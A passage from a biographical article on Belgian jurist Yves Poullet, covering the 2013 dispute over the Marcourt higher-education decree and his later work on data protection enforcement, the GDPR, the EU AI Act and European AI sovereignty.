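On the main issue, the two sides largely agreed about what the decree would do. UCL complained that it would obstruct a university that wanted to grow outside its region, which the five rectors thought was a good thing. New courses would have to go through the pole and ARES, to stop two universities from offering the same degree in the same town with the same public money. The rectors gave the example of Mons, where UCL had absorbed the FUCaM and now competed with the University of Mons in management and the human sciences.

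Delvaux presented this as a threat to freedom of thought. The rectors replied that academic freedom belongs to the teacher, who decides what to teach and can speak freely while teaching. They argued that a university's freedom to run its own affairs is a separate matter, and that whoever pays for the university can legitimately limit that freedom. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle how tight the limits should be.

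They also disagreed about whether students benefit from a university nearby. UCL cited studies that found that distance had no effect on access to university. The rectors answered that distance did matter in the poorer towns from Liège to Tournai, but conceded that it mattered less between Ottignies and Arlon. Namur lies on that line, so the case for having universities nearby was weakest in Poullet's own region.

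The letter was unusually harsh for one between rectors. The five accused UCL of "pure désinformation", intellectual dishonesty and directing supporters to a magazine's online poll, and they objected to its urging students to demonstrate. Some *hautes écoles* also opposed the draft, and by UCL's count, they and UCL together had about 54,000 students. Delvaux also pointed out that a student federation and a staff union had not backed the reform. The five rectors countered that many heads of *hautes écoles* agreed with them.

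The letter was quite a change of alliance for Poullet. Two years earlier he had reportedly been urging a merger with UCL, and now he signed a statement that the Académie Louvain had favoured a network based on the old Catholic and secular blocs and had reached its limits as a result. His views may not have changed very much. The signatories also praised the academies' achievements, and Delvaux himself said in La Quinzaine that his colleagues from Namur and Saint-Louis spoke up at every meeting of the academy's rectors to preserve and extend its work. Poullet may still have wanted close cooperation with UCL but preferred the minister's plan once UCL had refused a merger on federal terms, though a joint letter can't confirm that this was his reasoning.

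Namur was already working across the divide between Catholic and public institutions. In 2012 it opened a master's degree in the architecture of computer systems at Marche, in the province of Luxembourg, with the public University of Liège and Henallux, a Catholic *haute école*. The rectors cited the degree as an example of what poles could do together.

### What the decree settled

The government reached a compromise on 17 January 2013 that allowed it to finish the bill but left the Catholic *hautes écoles* bitter. Parliament voted the decree on 6 November, and it is dated 7 November. Charlier and Molitor (2015) describe its effects in *Le décret définissant le paysage de l'enseignement supérieur (« décret Marcourt »)*. The five poles (Brussels, Hainaut, Liège-Luxembourg, Louvain and Namur) became legal bodies. ARES became the common forum for all of higher education, and universities, *hautes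 écoles* and art schools got new rules on how students progress through their courses.

The decree put the regional principle ahead of the freedom to choose partners, but it did not change the funding system. UCL had argued from the start that the fixed budget caused the competition between universities and that no new structure would end it. The five rectors agreed that the fixed budget was a bad principle and that the draft did not address it. In 2015 Charlier and Molitor noted that the sector was still waiting for a decree on funding.

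### A new name, and seats on other boards

The FUNDP became the University of Namur during the same quarrel. Poullet signed the open letter as rector of the "Université de Namur", while UCL's special issue used both names. L'appel saw the new names of several universities as a sign that they were turning towards their towns and provinces, which suited the minister's map. The new name dropped Notre-Dame de la Paix (Our Lady of Peace), but the university kept its tie with the Jesuits. Its statutes still reserve three seats in the general assembly for representatives of the order (Université de Namur, 2024).

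Poullet also sat on the board of ARES, the body he had defended in the letter. In the draft that the rectors discussed, this board had a president and 29 other members, drawn from the institutions' staff and students. He was also on the boards of the Agence universitaire de la Francophonie (AUF), an international association of French-speaking universities, and the FNRS, the fund that finances much of the scientific research in French-speaking Belgium. The five rectors had promised that the decree would leave the FNRS untouched, and called it the sanctuary of the freedom to do research. Poullet's term as rector ended in 2017, when he became professor emeritus.

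## What has he done and argued since becoming emeritus in 2017?

Since he stopped being rector, Poullet has taught in France, helped run Namur's digital research institute and decided cases for Belgium's data protection regulator. Most of his writing since then is about AI and how the law should control it.

### Posts since 2017

The Namur Digital Institute (NaDI) brings together the university's research centres on digital technology in the sciences and humanities. According to Degrave and colleagues, Poullet returned after serving as rector to help manage it. His University of Namur profile lists him as co-chair, but the latest events in that profile date from about 2020. In September 2024 Belgium's Data Protection Authority introduced him as a member of NaDI without mentioning a role as chair, so he may have stepped down by then.

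In 2017 he also joined the ETHICS laboratory at the Catholic University of Lille, where he has worked on AI, robots, genetic data and transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome human limits. The profile also lists a post at JUNIA, an engineering school in Lille, and a visiting professorship at the Catholic University of Lyon. It gives no end dates, so it is unclear whether he still teaches in either city. He has also served on the commission that reviews Interpol's files, according to the author's note in Belli and Gaspar's *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (2025), which contains his main recent essay on AI.

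From January 2022 to December 2025 he was one of four Namur leaders of NHNAI, a project on a "new humanism" in the age of neuroscience and AI. He wrote about freedom and these technologies with Laurent and four others in *IA, neurosciences et technologies* (2023). In February 2023 the four leaders and a colleague asked, in the title of a press piece, whether there was any democratic debate about technologies that were going to dictate our lives.

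### Back at the regulator

Poullet had thought the old Privacy Commission too weak. By 2024 he was one of six external members who shared in the decisions of the Data Protection Authority's Litigation Chamber, which can enforce the law by handling complaints, ordering organisations to change their practices and imposing fines.

The chamber had made about 700 decisions by September 2024, when it held a conference for its fifth anniversary. The Autorité de protection des données' *Rapport du colloque « 5 ans de la Chambre Contentieuse »* (2024) shows that the power to punish had brought new difficulties. Organisations can appeal its decisions to the Market Court, a section of the Brussels court of appeal. The chamber's president, Hielke Hijmans, cited a European Commission figure that 39% of such appeals succeeded in Belgium, the highest rate in the EU. In one case the court cut a fine to one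 euro.

Poullet spoke about the conflict between privacy and freedom of expression. Suppose a newspaper reported a man's conviction in 1995, and the article still appears when people search for his name. He can ask the search engine to remove the link from those results, which leaves the article unchanged, or ask the newspaper to remove his name from the article. Poullet distinguished the two requests because the newspaper published the facts, while the search engine only makes them easier to find.

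He said that neither right takes precedence over the other, so the chamber has to weigh them in each case. It considers the person's role in public life, the type of data, whether the source was public and how much time has passed. But a society also needs newspaper archives to remember its past, and the chamber has held that a wish to erase one's own history is not enough reason to change them.

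He was less sure about who counts as a journalist. The chamber had followed European case law in extending journalists' protection to people outside the profession. Poullet wondered how far that protection should extend to ordinary bloggers, and how much of the profession's code of ethics they should have to accept in return.

His membership ended by 25 April 2025. On that date, the external members left and the chamber's director began to decide alone, according to the Autorité de protection des données' *Rapport annuel 2025*. Poullet had told the conference that he regretted this change because decisions might become less nuanced and objective. He was losing his seat, but Hijmans disliked the reform too.

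### Where data protection law falls short

In *Conclusions*, Poullet (2019) closed a volume on whether algorithms in the courts would improve judges or diminish justice. His 2020 book, *Le RGPD face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle*, addressed the challenges AI creates for the GDPR.

The GDPR covers a good deal of AI. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants is using personal data, so it needs a lawful basis and must follow the usual rules on transparency, access and correction. Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 35 requires an advance study of the risks, called an impact assessment, when a use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

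In his 2025 chapter in Belli and Gaspar, Poullet identifies two places where this is not enough. The first is purpose, which the GDPR still requires to be specific. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act similarly defined AI by the objectives that people set for it. But a large language model has no particular purpose when its developer trains it, and other companies may later use it for a companion chatbot or an advertising campaign. This is awkward for Poullet's older approach, which started from the purpose of a database.

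The second is the range of harms. A GDPR impact assessment covers only data protection, and Poullet thinks the regulation gives too little guidance on how to carry one out. In a 2023 essay that he quotes in the chapter, he wanted AI assessments to also cover discrimination, social justice, the environment, the rule of law and democracy. A bank, for example, might use accurate data about every loan applicant and still turn down people from one district far more often than others. No applicant could discover this from their own file, because the pattern shows up only when someone compares files.

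### The "third way"

The chapter, "AI and EU: a 'third way'?", began as a talk at a conference organised by Tsinghua University in Beijing in November 2023. Poullet revised it to reflect the political agreement on the AI Act that December. It is about how the EU can direct AI development according to its own values when the biggest technology companies are American and Chinese. He sums up American policy as everything for the market, and Chinese policy as AI in the service of the state. He admits that the first summary is partly wrong and the second is close to a caricature.

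Poullet argues that the EU's main advantage is its market. The AI Act applies to a foreign company if it sells an AI system in the EU or if people there use the system's output. A company that wants European customers therefore has to follow European rules, and may find it convenient to follow them everywhere. He calls this "a certain EU legal 'imperialism'", though he broadly approves of it.

His example is the American platform X, formerly Twitter. In December 2023 the European Commission began investigating it under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The investigation covered illegal content, measures against manipulation, researchers' access to data, and the blue tick, which users could buy although it suggested that an account was authentic. The case is good evidence that EU law can reach foreign companies, but much weaker evidence that they will apply European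 rules in their home countries.

The second part of the argument is about what Poullet calls co-regulation, in which legislators set the aims and companies work out the means together with public bodies and other interested groups. The duties increase with the risk. Lognoul (2024), in *L'intelligence artificielle*, counted four levels of risk in the Commission's original proposal. Poullet counts five categories, because the negotiators had added general-purpose models.

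| Category | Poullet's examples | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable risk | Social scoring, manipulation, emotion recognition at work or school | Bans the practice |
| High risk | Selecting employees, evaluating students, police uses | Requires risk assessment and human oversight |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Requires information about training data, and more from the most powerful models |
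| Hidden uses of AI | Deepfakes | Requires disclosure |
| Low risk | Other applications | Leaves them to self-regulation |

He particularly welcomes the duty to assess high-risk systems in advance. Traditional law sets rules and punishes people after they break them. Under this duty, a company has to identify the risks before it sells or uses the system, reduce them, disclose what remains and keep checking. Poullet admits that this means more paperwork and thinks only high-risk systems and general-purpose models justify it.

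He wants to go further and include other groups in writing technical standards, a job traditionally done by engineers. A company that follows official European standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the law, so the people who write them decide much of what the law means in practice. Poullet also worries about rivalry between regulators. A hiring system might concern the data protection authority, the equality body and the competition authority, which could give contradictory orders. He proposes permanent forums where they would have to talk to one another. Belgium has since moved a little in this direction. The Autorité de protection des données reports that its Litigation Chamber began working with the telecoms regulator and the competition authority in 2025.

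The final AI Act is weaker than the law Poullet described. He relied on a draft Article 4, which required companies to do their best to follow six principles, including human oversight, fairness and environmental well-being. In the final text, Article 4 is about making sure staff understand AI, and the ethical principles appear only in the non-binding preamble. He also wrote that accredited outside bodies would check high-risk systems. Under Article 43, the providers of many such systems, including hiring systems, do the checks themselves.

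This is a problem for an approach that depends on companies judging their own risks. In the preface to the same book, Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN special rapporteur on privacy, mentions the concern that vested interests could influence evaluations. Outside participation would be one way to limit that influence.

### Debate and collective action

In another chapter on participation, "Intelligence artificielle: plaidoyer pour un débat multipartite et des actions collectives" (2025), Poullet called for debate among many parties and for collective action. The chapter appeared in a book on human control of AI edited by Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois. AfIA (2023), the French AI association, links her to a chair in responsible AI.

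Both proposals fit his view that AI can harm whole groups. In the bank example, a rejected applicant probably won't notice the pattern and has little reason to go to court over one loan. Consumer groups, trade unions or equality bodies could look for such patterns before the bank starts using the system, and an association could bring a case afterwards.

The European Parliament wanted to require the first of these. Under its draft, organisations using high-risk AI, apart from smaller firms, would have had to inform the groups concerned and involve them as far as possible in the assessment. The final Act only suggests this, in its preamble.

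Collective action has met legal setbacks in Belgium. The GDPR lets an association complain on behalf of people who have mandated it. Noyb, the association founded by Max Schrems, selected its targets in advance, used automated tools to find suspected violations, and told complainants how to mandate it. In June 2025, after Poullet and the other external members had left, the Litigation Chamber dismissed several of these complaints as an abuse of rights. It had earlier accepted a noyb complaint that the complainant had initiated, but the Market Court annulled that decision as well.

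The chamber had a legal reason for its position, since a mandate is supposed to come from the person affected. But an association that investigates widespread practices will often find a violation before it has identified a victim. The AI Act may offer a better route, because consumer organisations can now enforce it through representative actions.

### The EU Court and the AI Act

Also in 2025, Poullet and Michaël Lognoul, a Namur researcher, published an article in the *Revue du Droit des Technologies de l'Information* that considered several judgments of the EU Court of Justice in relation to the AI Act. The Court had been ruling on automated decisions under the GDPR before the Act existed, so judges and companies now have to work out how the two laws fit together.

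In the SCHUFA case, for example, a German credit agency had calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. De Cooman discusses four disputes about the article in light of the judgment, including whether a nominal human check is enough to escape it and whether people have a right to an explanation.

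The AI Act adds duties at other stages of the same loan. It classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the provider must test and document the system before selling it. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role in it. In the "third way" chapter, Poullet calls this right to an explanation more or less a copy of Article 22. It is somewhat wider, because it also covers decisions a person makes with the system's help.

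Poullet left the question of compensation open in that chapter because the EU was discussing a separate directive on liability for AI. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, a link that victims can rarely prove. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, as Saba Parsa of UCLouvain Saint-Louis notes. Victims must now rely mainly on national law and the EU's revised rules on defective products.

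Poullet seems to have become less confident that the EU's digital laws fit together. In the "third way" chapter he described them as a coherent framework. In 2026 he wrote the closing chapter of a Dalloz volume on the coherence of data law. In the chapter's title he jokingly asks whether the conference had at least been coherent, "à défaut de cohérence du droit des données" (for want of coherence in data law), taking the law's lack of coherence for granted.

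### Can rules make Europe sovereign?

The most serious objection to the "third way" is that Europe can't become independent in AI by regulating other people's products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls for a "third pathway" of its own that goes beyond a choice between innovation and regulation. It wants public money to attract private investors, so that promising European start-ups do not move abroad or sell to foreign buyers. It also supports EuroStack, a plan to make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud companies and chip makers.

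Poullet concedes much of this. He writes that the EU leads in making rules but not necessarily in business, and he cites Commission figures of about €3.2 billion for AI investment in Europe in 2016 and €12.1 billion in North America. But he hopes a European certificate will help European companies both at home and in export markets.

AlgoSoc (2025), a Dutch research programme, defends regulation more fully. It argues that Europe will have no technological sovereignty unless people buy European AI, and that good rules encourage them to buy. Such rules make reliable products easier for doctors or farmers to find, reduce legal risk for investors and ease consumers' worries. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that rules only slow companies down. But an American company that meets the rules gets the same certificate and trust, so regulation alone gives European suppliers little advantage,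 and Carnegie's point about capital and infrastructure still holds.

The Commission itself has reconsidered the burden, and on 19 November 2025 it proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* supports clearer duties and more consistent procedures, but distinguishes this simplification from deregulation. At the end of his chapter, Poullet had already worried that the European model might be "excessively administrative". He hoped it would set a good example, but doubted that private companies would accept it or that it could lead to an international consensus.

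### Honours

In 2018 Larcier published a volume of essays in Poullet's honour, *Law, Norms and Freedoms in Cyberspace*, in the CRIDS's series. Many of the contributors were his former doctoral students, as Degrave and colleagues mention in their opening tribute.

According to his University of Namur profile, the Club des juristes, a French legal think tank, awarded Poullet the Olivier Debouzy prize in 2019 for challenging legal thinking. The winning book was his essay on privacy in the digital society, which Larcier published that year.

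He is also a member of the Royal Academy of Belgium's Technology and Society class. This is his best-documented honour, mentioned in both the 2018 tribute and the author's note in Belli and Gaspar. A lecture for the Academy led to a book on ethics, human rights and the digital society, which his profile lists as forthcoming.

The profile is the only source for the prize and two other distinctions. Poullet held a Francqui chair, a visiting lectureship, at the FUCaM in Mons, on "A jurist's journey on the Internet planet". The profile gives no date, but the FUCaM merged into UCL in 2011, so he must have held the chair before becoming emeritus. In 2019 Digital Wallonia, the Walloon region's digital programme, named him one of its "Champions".
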